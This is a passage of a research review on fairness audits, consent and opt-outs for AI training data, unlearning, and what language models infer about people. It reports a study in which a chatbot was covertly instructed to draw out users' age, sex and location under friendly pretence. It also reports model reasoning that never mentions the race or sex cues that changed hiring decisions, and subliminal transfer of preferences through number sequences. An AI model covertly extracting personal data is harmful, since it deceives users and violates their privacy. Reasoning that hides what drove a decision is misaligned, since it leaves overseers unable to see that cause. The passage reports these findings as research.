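Both methods make the lender that openly uses group membership (the aware model) look better than the one that doesn't (the unaware model). Assigning people to groups overstates the gap for the unaware model, because the auditor guesses group from the same variable that the lender uses to decide. Counting fractions measures the gap correctly for the unaware model but fails badly for the aware one, because it splits every approval in a district between both groups in the same way, even though the lender approved only members of group 1.

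Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, found the same pattern in real mortgage applications where the applicants' true race was known. Assigning each person to one group generally exaggerated disparities, and the size of the error depended heavily on how sure the auditor had to be before assigning someone. Counting each person as fractions of several groups tended to understate disparities. An auditor who reports both figures at least shows how much the result depends on the method.

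Papageorgiou notes that the accuracy rates reported for these estimation tools are often unreliable and vary between demographic groups. In Europe, making the estimates means processing sensitive data, so an organisation that estimates ethnicity to avoid collecting it still needs a legal exception.

Other methods try to find the groups without any records of race or sex. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, fit a statistical model that sorts people into hidden groups based on patterns in their other data. For yes-or-no outcomes, they let the analyst choose the grouping with the smallest gap in outcomes. That may help in building a model, but it would be a bad way to audit one, because it favours groupings that show little unfairness. The hidden groups also may not correspond to race or sex.

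### Letting someone else hold the attribute

A trusted third party, such as a regulator or a statistics office, could hold the attribute instead and report only totals. The Federal Reserve Board did something similar when it matched credit files with Social Security records.

Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) proposed ways to train and check a model on encrypted attributes. In the basic method, a female applicant records her sex as 1, splits it into two random-looking numbers that sum to 1, such as 812 and −811, and sends one number to the bank and the other to the regulator. A man does the same with 0. To count the women among approved applicants, the bank and the regulator each add up their own numbers for those applicants, then add the two totals. Neither learns any individual's sex. In practice, the arithmetic wraps around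 like a clock, so that a single number reveals nothing.

This protects people less well when groups are small. If the bank asks about a list with one name on it, the total reveals that person's sex. The two organisations could also break the scheme by pooling their numbers. The scheme relies on applicants to answer truthfully, too. Wang and colleagues note that some people withhold their gender when they apply for jobs in fields dominated by the other sex, because they fear discrimination. An audit may therefore miss the people with the most reason to worry about discrimination.

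Under European law, Article 4a forbids an organisation from passing the sensitive data it holds to anyone else, so a bank that has collected applicants' ethnicity under that article apparently cannot give it to an independent auditor. The bank would have to run the audit itself, or arrange for applicants to give the information directly to someone with a separate legal right to hold it.

### Which inputs people consider fair

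Legal lists of forbidden attributes are short, but people object to many other inputs. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* surveyed 576 people about the data used by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Respondents mostly accepted the use of a defendant's current charges and criminal record. They were much less willing to accept the use of his education, his social life or the criminal records of his family and friends, none of which American discrimination law directly protects.

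The respondents disagreed considerably about particular inputs. But the researchers could predict with more than 85% accuracy whether a person would call an input fair, using that person's own ratings of eight properties of the input, such as its relevance and whether people can control it. This suggests that people apply similar principles and disagree mostly about the facts, such as whether trouble at school leads to crime. Better evidence might settle some of those disagreements.

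People want more than predictive power before they accept a use of data as fair. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans what information car insurers and lenders may fairly use. She told them that the data predicted claims or defaults, but they still drew sharp distinctions between types of data, such as credit scores and web-browsing history. They wanted a logical connection between the data and the outcome. They also objected to categories that lump together people who differ morally, as when a lender treats everyone who has missed a payment alike, whatever the reason.

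People's opinions about whether algorithms should use race or gender depend partly on what they think blindness to these traits achieves. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) asked people about algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Most disliked the use of race or gender, but support for it rose substantially after they read a short passage explaining that blind algorithms could cause more Black or female defendants to be detained. The effect was similar among the general public, computer scientists and lawyers. Many respondents seem to have favoured blindness because they expected it to help disadvantaged groups, so a survey that doesn't mention its effects will make support for it look firmer than it is.

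All these studies concern American institutions, and Europeans might answer differently. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues found that Americans' political views and personal experience of bail affected which inputs they thought fair in bail decisions. A public panel chosen only for its mix of ages, sexes and races could therefore give a one-sided answer about which inputs to forbid.

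## What happens when an AI may learn only from data people agreed to share?

A language model loses little general ability when its developer leaves out websites whose owners object to AI training, at least at the model sizes researchers have tested. But owners have trouble enforcing their objections, because they can seldom tell whether a developer used their pages and have no easy way to get them out of a finished model.

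A consent rule protects the people whose data an AI learns from, even if they never use the AI or hear of it. This differs from deleting sex from a credit model's data, which protects the people the model scores.

### What people can agree to

A patient might let a hospital scan her lungs to treat her but not want the scan used to train software. She might accept software that detects tumours but not software that prices insurance, and she might later change her mind. European law recognises all these distinctions. Under the GDPR, an organisation must state why it collects personal data and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. If it relies on consent, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful, so it is unclear what should happen to a model that has already learned from the scan.

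With text on the web, developers rarely ask. *Crawlers*, programs that visit pages automatically and copy them, collect whatever they can reach unless the site objects. A site usually objects in a file called robots.txt, for example with these lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

They ask GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to gather training data, to stay away from the whole site. The convention dates from the 1990s, when the visitors were mostly search engines, and it relies on good faith. Liu and colleagues (2025) used websites they controlled to test which AI crawlers obey it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that this study and another found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did. Common Crawl is a non-profit web archive that supplies much of the text in training corpora. But Deck (2026),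 in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that the AI company Perplexity has used undeclared crawlers to get round the file.

Even when a crawler obeys a website's rules, the site's owner sets those rules and may not be the person with the most at stake. A forum's owner decides for everyone who posts there, and a newspaper decides for the people in its stories. An artist may depend on whatever settings her hosting company offers. Opt-out registers partly address this by listing individual works, so that an artist can object to the use of copies on sites she doesn't run. But developers have to consult the register, and a register that lists works by web address misses copies posted at new addresses.

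### How fast websites have objected

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three widely used training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service going back to 2016. It counted text in *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a language model processes, and classed a token as restricted if its site completely barred at least one of the crawlers the study tracked.

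Robots.txt files restricted about 1% of the tokens in these corpora in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and it reached nearly 45% for news sites in that group. Terms of service restricted 45–55% of all tokens, but most crawlers don't read them.

The two signals often contradicted each other, and some sites named the wrong crawlers. About 4.5% of sites barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic said were not its crawlers, but did not bar its real one, ClaudeBot. Among the largest sources in C4, sites holding 25.9% of the text barred OpenAI's crawlers, while sites holding only 4.1% barred Meta's. A site has to name each crawler it wants to keep out, so the gap probably arose because site owners had heard of ChatGPT, rather than because they trusted Meta more.

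Restrictions have kept growing since, but probably more slowly. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites fully blocked GPTBot, as did 13.4% of the top hundred thousand and 25.2% of the top thousand. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) reported a figure of 16.8% for sites in the top ten thousand with a readable robots.txt file. AnswerIndex had first reported 25.2%, because it counted sites that refused to show it the file as blocking all crawlers. The two studies used different lists of sites, but 16.8% is about what one would have expected from the 2025 figures. A survey of earlier work in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) also describes a surge followed by slower growth.

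Deck reports that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now disallow all bots by default. Dow Jones, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, began doing so in May 2026, with exceptions for about 60 approved bots. Three of those belong to OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. For publishers in this position, objecting is partly a way to start negotiating payment.

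### One signal for every crawler

Listing crawlers one by one is a poor way for site owners to express how their data may be used. Longpre and colleagues recommended letting them specify the use instead, such as search but not AI training. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, recommends that publishers combine thirteen techniques, which suggests that there is no settled way to express these preferences yet.

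The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has been working for nearly two years on a common vocabulary for stating preferences about how AI uses content. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the August 2026 draft, has two categories, AI training and search. A site can allow or disallow each, and if it does neither, its preference is "unknown". When two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. Training means using material to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content, so a lender's scoring model would fall outside the definition. Keller and Thomson state that the vocabulary doesn't ensure anyone follows the preferences, and the IETF working group has not yet agreed on the definitions.

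On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a simpler signal, which Anthropic's Kevin Kelley had proposed in a separate draft. A site adds a group of ordinary robots.txt rules under a special name, and those rules cover AI training by every participating company. According to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026), an existing rule that bars all crawlers does not count, so a site that has one still has to add the new rules. At the start of November, none of the companies was honouring the new rules. OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to do so "in the coming months".

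The IETF has not endorsed the proposal, but Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects that it may become the standard in practice because the companies are so large. She regrets that it has no equivalent rule for search, and notes that the industry's attention has moved to what AI systems read while answering questions. A chatbot may still summarise the pages of a site that has opted out of training. The companies also interpret the signal differently. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google the signal will also cover some of what AI systems read while answering questions.

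Text can also get into the training data when a site allows an AI to read its pages but not to train on them. Suppose a site blocks GPTBot but lets ChatGPT fetch a page when a user asks about it. The text of the page then appears in the user's conversation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if the company trains on conversations without removing such text, the page enters the training data.

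Some people don't want a more effective opt-out. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access to public information is one of the main benefits of an open internet, because people use it to find, preserve and analyse what is online. Longpre and colleagues had a similar worry, because many sites that want to stop AI companies also shut out Common Crawl, whose archive academics have used in more than 10,000 papers.

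### What it costs to respect objections

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much performance this restriction sacrifices by training the same model twice. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. One version learned from 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The other learned from the same corpus after the researchers removed every page whose site barred AI crawlers as of January 2025, about 8% of the total.

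The objections had to be applied retroactively because Common Crawl, the source of the pages, checks robots.txt only when it collects a page. A page collected in 2015 stays in the archive even if its owner objected in 2023.

| Test | Random guessing | With all sites | Without sites that opted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | – | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
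| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 |

The model that respected the opt-outs scored 0.3 points higher on average, but only because of Winogrande; on the other nine tests it scored 0.3 points lower. Neither difference means much. On some of these tests both models did little better than guessing, so we can't tell from those scores whether losing the data would weaken a skill that a model had learned. The result is good evidence that respecting opt-outs does little harm to a small model's performance, but weaker evidence that the same is true of a large one.

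Removing 1,158 news publishers as well, another 4% or so of the text, made almost no difference. Medicine was the exception. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites and trained it on 100 billion more. Its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, was 63.0 when the added text included medical sites that had opted out, and 61.4 when it didn't. Including those sites brought no gain on that test when the model was trained on only 100 billion tokens in all. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that specialised sources may matter more to models trained for longer.

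News mattered so little partly because other sites copy it. A search of both corpora for passages of 50 consecutive tokens that matched the *New York Times* found them in 0.354% of documents before the filtering and 0.267% after it, so about three quarters of the matches survived. Much of what survived was republished articles. This is the problem of redundant encoding again, since a newspaper can keep crawlers off its own site, but the same words remain available elsewhere, often on a site that never objected to crawling.

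An average score can also miss changes in a model's training data. Among 3,668 news outlets, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. In FineWeb, a large corpus of web text, the share of tokens from the highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. They did not show that blocking caused the fall, and the corpus improved by another measure, the share of text that a classifier rated as educational.

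### Models built on permission

Respecting opt-outs still treats silence as permission. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, were stricter and used only text in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anybody reuse it for any purpose. They collected eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code and old books. They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

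The Comma models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which were trained with similar computing power but on ordinary web data. They did well on coding and exam questions and worse on everyday common sense, which is plausible for models trained on many papers and few blogs. But those Llama models came out in 2023, and by 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3, at roughly the same size, performed far better after training on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the larger Comma run. Some of that gap is due to the amount of training and some to the choice of data, but this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

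An open licence isn't quite consent to AI training either. Someone who released an essay under one in 2010 agreed to let anyone reuse it, but could hardly have expected it to be used to train a chatbot.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss public project that applied Fan and colleagues' approach at a much larger scale, with several of the same researchers. The Apertus models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. The team removed data from old crawls if a site's current robots.txt file objected. They also used a training method that skips some tokens when calculating errors, which makes it harder for the model to recite a passage word for word. On multilingual tests, Apertus came close to the best models whose developers publish their data and methods, and rivalled some whose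 developers publish only the parameters. It is the best evidence so far that retroactive opt-outs are practical for a large model. Nobody trained a second Apertus with the excluded sites, so the exact effect of removing them on performance is unknown.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) addresses the case of an owner who is willing to contribute data but wants to be able to withdraw it later. Each owner copies part of a shared model trained on public data, trains the copy on her own data without sending that data to anyone, and hands over the resulting parameters, known as an *expert*. A component of the combined model selects which experts to use for each token. If an owner withdraws, her expert is removed, and the rest of the model works without retraining.

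The largest version had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion at a time. Across 31 tests, adding the owners' experts gave an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. Switching off an owner's expert removes only what went into that expert. If the owner's articles were also in the public data, perhaps as copies on other sites, the shared model has already learned from them. Anyone who has downloaded the expert can also keep using it.

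### Taking data back

Withdrawing data is much harder with an ordinary model. Each training update to the parameters depends on the earlier ones, so one article affects everything the model learns after it, and a developer can't simply subtract the article's contribution later.

The only certain method is to train again without the article. Developers can make this cheaper by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. A single request then means retraining one model out of 20. But requests arrive from all over. If 20 people withdraw and their data are spread at random, the developer should expect to retrain

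20 × (1 − (19/20)²⁰) ≈ 13

of the 20 models. Each one also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which may make it worse.

Other *unlearning* methods adjust the finished model, for example by training it to predict the unwanted text badly. They take far less computation, but it is hard to show that they worked. A model that no longer reproduces an article may still contain the facts in it, and further training can sometimes bring the text back. Whether it is enough to stop the model from reproducing the text depends on what the owner objected to. It might satisfy a novelist who fears pirated copies, but not a patient who wants a company to know nothing about her.

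Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete the whole model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the photos stored by users who had closed their accounts and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, the company behind the Weight Watchers programme had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that these regulators may also order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully.

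Such an order takes away what the company gained from the data, so it deters misuse better than deleting the data alone. The maker of a photo app can rebuild a face-recognition model, but deleting a large language model because of one forum's posts would throw away an enormous amount of work that used other data. I expect regulators will rarely order this. If the company has already published the parameters, it can't recall the copies.

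### Can an outsider check?

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The official template asks for the most heavily used web domains, usually the top 10%. The Dolma dataset drew on about 45 million domains, so its summary could leave out 40 million. A large newspaper would probably be listed, but a person with a small blog could learn little from the summary about whether their writing was used. Readers must also trust the company to describe its data honestly.

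A *membership test* checks the model itself for evidence that it was trained on a particular text. The simplest kind measures how well the model predicts the text, on the theory that it should do better on one it was trained on. But a model may also predict a text well because the text is full of stock phrases or because others have quoted it.

Suppose a test flags 10% of the articles a model was trained on and 5% of those it wasn't. The test is nearly useless for a single article, since it misses nine out of ten that the developer used. But if a publisher has 1,000 articles, the test should flag about 100 if they were in the training data and about 50 if they weren't, and luck is very unlikely to explain such a difference. The 5% is hard to measure, because the publisher needs articles of the same kind that could not have been in the training data. Newer articles are unsuitable because they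 mention new people and events, which alone makes them harder for the model to predict.

Fan and colleagues' experiment shows that training on opted-out sites can leave little trace in a model's answers. They gave their models part of a *New York Times* article and asked them to pick the real continuation. The model trained on all sites was right 50.6% of the time, compared with 48.6% for the one trained without the opted-out sites. With 1,000 questions, chance could easily produce that difference. A version of Meta's Llama 3.2 of about the same size scored 49.9%, but an outsider can't infer from that score what data Meta used.

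Long passages recited word for word are stronger evidence. They show that the model was trained on the text, but the developer may have taken it from a site that republished it rather than from the newspaper's own site. The most reliable check is to search the training corpus itself, which people can do with the Common Pile because its makers published it. Developers can avoid that check by keeping their data secret, and those that used data without permission presumably have the most reason to do so.

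### What other people's consent reveals

Suppose a shop persuades 10,000 customers to share their medical records. Of these, 1,000 regularly buy a certain pair of products, and 700 of the 1,000 have diabetes. The shop can now estimate a 70% chance of diabetes for any other customer who regularly buys the pair, even a woman who refused to share her records.

No single volunteer can do much about this. If one of those with diabetes withdraws, the estimate falls from 70% to 69.97%. A method called *differentially private* training strictly limits how far any one person's record can affect a model. It protects the volunteers well but doesn't protect the woman, whose record was never in the data.

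Refusing to share data can itself reveal something about a person. Suppose an insurer asks 1,000 customers for their records, and 200 of them have an expensive condition. Nine in ten of the healthy customers agree, because they expect a discount, but only three in ten of the ill ones do. Of the 220 people who refuse, 140 are ill, so the insurer's estimate of the chance that someone who refuses is ill rises from 20% to 64%. Employers seem to have guessed in much the same way under ban-the-box rules, but here each healthy person who agrees raises the estimate for those who refuse.

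The same problem is easier to see in text. A man who posts about his sister's depression can consent to the use of his post, even though his sister may not know the post exists.

To protect people like her, the law would have to restrict what organisations infer as well as what they collect. The GDPR may already restrict inferences about the most sensitive topics, if Papageorgiou is right that it covers estimates as well as recorded facts.

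### Does consent make a system behave better?

One can object that consent has little to do with alignment, because it concerns where the data came from rather than what the system does with them. If all the lender's past customers had agreed to the use of their records, the unaware model would still approve the same people. Many openly licensed papers describe dangerous viruses. If careful newspapers opt out while partisan sites stay in, respecting their choices might make a model's answers about politics slightly worse.

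All of that seems correct to me, but it assumes that values matter only in how a system behaves. The patient whose scan trained an insurance model against her wishes has a complaint even if the model is accurate and never scores her. A developer who ignored her refusal failed to respect her autonomy, and the model can't undo that by behaving well afterwards. For her, the restriction succeeds once the developer leaves the scan out.

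Consent is much easier to satisfy than the other reasons for withholding data, because the developer only has to leave the data out. A lender that deletes sex from its records still has to check what happened to women's approval rates. But if a patient declines to share her scan and the developer really does leave it out, the developer doesn't owe her a test of the finished model, though it still owes one to everyone else.

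## Can a language model work out what it was not told?

Language models can often work out personal details that someone has removed from a text. In experiments, they have also learned facts that no single training document stated, though less reliably. They can also pick up another model's preferences from lists of numbers.

Redundant encoding is harder to find in free text than in the lender's table, because text has no columns to check. A place name, a hobby or a turn of phrase may reveal what someone deleted.

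### Guessing facts about a writer

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, an online comment complaining about an intersection on the writer's way to work, where he always got stuck waiting for a "hook turn". The comment didn't mention where he lived. GPT-4 named Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and recorded by hand what the comments revealed about eight personal attributes. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (62.5%), with 86% for location and 78% for age. Using GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as using human readers.

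This doesn't mean that GPT-4 could profile 85% of Reddit users, because the researchers picked forums where people were likely to give away personal details and counted only attributes that a human reader felt quite sure about. Their labels were also inferences, which the users had not confirmed.

Staab and colleagues then used a commercial tool to remove places, dates, ages, organisations and similar details from the comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. The table groups the results by how hard the human readers had found each attribute to work out.

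| Difficulty for human readers | GPT-4, original text | GPT-4, after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Deletion helped most when the writer had stated the fact outright. It helped less when readers had to reason from hints, because the tool left regional slang and similar clues in place. Level 4 was an exception, probably because those cases often required readers to look up a name, such as the name of a local event, which the tool could remove.

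Current models are probably better at this than GPT-4, which is now old. In the same study, accuracy among Meta's Llama 2 models rose from 51% for the smallest to 66% for the largest.

A chatbot can also use conversation to draw out facts it was not given. Staab and colleagues secretly instructed one to find out where its users lived and their age and sex, while appearing to make friendly conversation. The users were simulated and were told not to reveal these things, but the chatbot still guessed right 59% of the time.

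A model's judgements can shift with the way a person writes, even when nobody asks it to guess anything about her. In 2024, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, none of which mentioned race, and asked about the people who had written them. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. In imaginary trials, they were also more likely to convict these speakers and sentence them to death. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the newer models answered much more favourably. Training on human feedback therefore seems to have suppressed openly racist answers without changing how the models judged the dialect.

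An employer can remove an applicant's race from a form, but her dialect may still suggest it in every sentence of her cover letter. Software could rewrite the letter in standard English, but then the employer would no longer be reading what she wrote.

### Three remedies on one hiring task

An employer that uses a language model to screen applicants could delete information about race and sex, tell the model to ignore it, or edit the numbers that represent it inside the model. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried all three in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by having models decide whom to interview and comparing their decisions on applications that differed only in cues about race or sex.

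They began with instructions, such as a reminder of discrimination law. With a short, simple prompt, the instructions kept the gap in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer would. With the same instructions, the gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, and was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap disappeared when these commercial models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

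The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the reverse of what Hofmann and colleagues found for dialect. Karvonen and Marks suspected one company's language about diversity was responsible, but the gap was about as large after they removed that language.

The judge in Michelson's trial could not see whether the jury had followed his instruction, and in one study, reading a model's reasoning also revealed little about what had influenced its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

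To test deletion, the researchers took anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni technology network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, even when instructed not to discriminate. The researchers chose colleges of similar standing in the same two cities, but an employer can still learn more than race from a candidate's college.

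Editing worked best. It is a relative of concept erasure, applied at every layer while the model runs. The researchers first ran the model on invented texts about people whose names or descriptions suggested their race, and found the direction that separated the average representations of the two groups. They then changed each representation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where u is that direction, with length 1, v·u is how far v lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 2 along this direction and the other averages 4, the edit sets everybody to 3 and leaves the other directions alone. The researchers did the same for sex.

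The remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on the college résumés, although it was derived from texts that signalled race in other ways. This is the best evidence that the models were inferring race from the colleges. Scores on a general exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

The instructions stayed in the prompt throughout, so the study doesn't show how well deletion or editing would work alone. An employer also needs access to a model's internals to edit them, so Karvonen and Marks could edit only open-weight models.

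### Facts that no training document states

A developer who wants to keep a dangerous fact out of a model can delete every document that states it, but hints may remain in other documents, each harmless by itself. *Out-of-context reasoning* means drawing a conclusion from facts that are scattered through the training data and don't appear in the prompt.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can work out what they were not told. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on thousands of statements about places with made-up names. One statement might give the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km, which fits every point on a circle around Sydney. A distance to another known city gives a second circle, and a third is usually enough to pick out one place. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from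 the unnamed place, so that no single statement revealed its location.

One of the hidden cities, City 50337, was Paris. When asked to name their hidden cities, the trained models were right 56% of the time. They could also often pick out a food that people eat in the city. The prompts contained no distances, and the training data contained no questions of this kind.

The study had five tasks. The results here are for GPT-3.5.

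| Task | What the model trained on | What it had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | The hidden city | Named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of single flips | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but the answers distinguished a 70% coin from an 80% one in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs | The formula | Stated most of the simple formulas, struggled with more complex ones |
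| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed formulas | Which two formulas | Poor, but better than chance |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

GPT-4 did better on all four tasks the researchers gave it. GPT-3.5 did worse when it read up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than when it trained on them, although the researchers didn't let it reason step by step about what it read.

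Treutlein and colleagues warned that the ability was unreliable, since results varied between training runs and with the wording of the question. They thought models of the time were unlikely to manage it where safety was at stake, because that would take much more complex reasoning. Their data also made the task easier than it would be with a real corpus, where the hints would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents.

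In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this result. They repeated several such tasks with Google's Gemma 3 and found that fine-tuning often did little more than add one fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the model's internal representation. The vector pushes the model towards a concept it already has. In the city task, they reproduced the effect by training a vector and adding it wherever the made-up name appeared.

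If this is right, the experiment only partly shows whether a model can work out censored knowledge. The model had already learned about Paris and its food in pretraining, and only had to connect a new name to the city. A developer who filters out a method for making a weapon hopes to leave the model with no concept of that method. The model would then have to assemble the method from its parts, which is harder.

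Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested a different kind of inference. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, but on no examples of their responses. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then put examples of one chatbot's behaviour in the prompt, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked GPT-4o its name. It could identify itself as Pangolin, but not reliably as either of the others. Examples of Axolotl's style made it less likely to call itself Axolotl.

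### Preferences hidden in numbers

In these experiments, a person could in principle delete the hints, because they can see how a distance to Sydney relates to Paris. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a case where nobody can see the connection, which they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls, then had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. A second model, the student, trained on the numbers without seeing the instruction, and afterwards often named the owl as its favourite animal.

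Cloud and colleagues found the effect when both models came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen. They also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its central step. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table that gives how much each output on the training data responds to a small change in each parameter. The teacher's outputs have then changed by about JΔ. The student's first training step, which tries to match them, is proportional to

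JᵀJΔ.

To see whether this step takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

Because the result cannot be negative, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change has no visible effect on the data.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates this. Let a be the model's liking for owls, and let its output on number tasks be 2a + b. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Raising the teacher's a to 1 raises its number output to 2. A student trained to output 2 adjusts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, and ends with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. It has acquired four fifths of the teacher's liking for owls by training only on numbers. A student with a different internal arrangement, whose number output is −2a + b, would end with a = −0.8 and dislike owls.

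The theorem covers only one small training step, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed a small network through its whole training. The teacher had learned to read handwritten digits. The student trained on random noise to copy only three extra outputs of the teacher, which had nothing to do with digits. It still read 55% of digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. On 78% of steps, the update pointed slightly in the direction that improved digit reading. When they removed that part of each update, accuracy dropped to 10%, but the student copied the extra outputs as well as before.

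Sharing a starting point with its teacher doesn't ensure that a student model picks up much of what it wasn't shown. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then had students copy only its answers about handwritten digits. In a small, simple network, the student made the clothing error about 40% as often as its teacher. In convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, the student hardly ever made the error, because the teacher's digit answers contained almost no information about it.

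### Is the effect an artefact?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to a popular shortcut. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original table of weights W₀ alone and adds a correction made from two much thinner tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The *rank* r is the width of the thin tables, and α scales the correction. For a 4,000-by-4,000 table, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

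Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, weaker at low and high ones, and absent with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile way to transmit behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also reports no effect with full fine-tuning in three models, but treats the result as evidence about how subliminal learning works.

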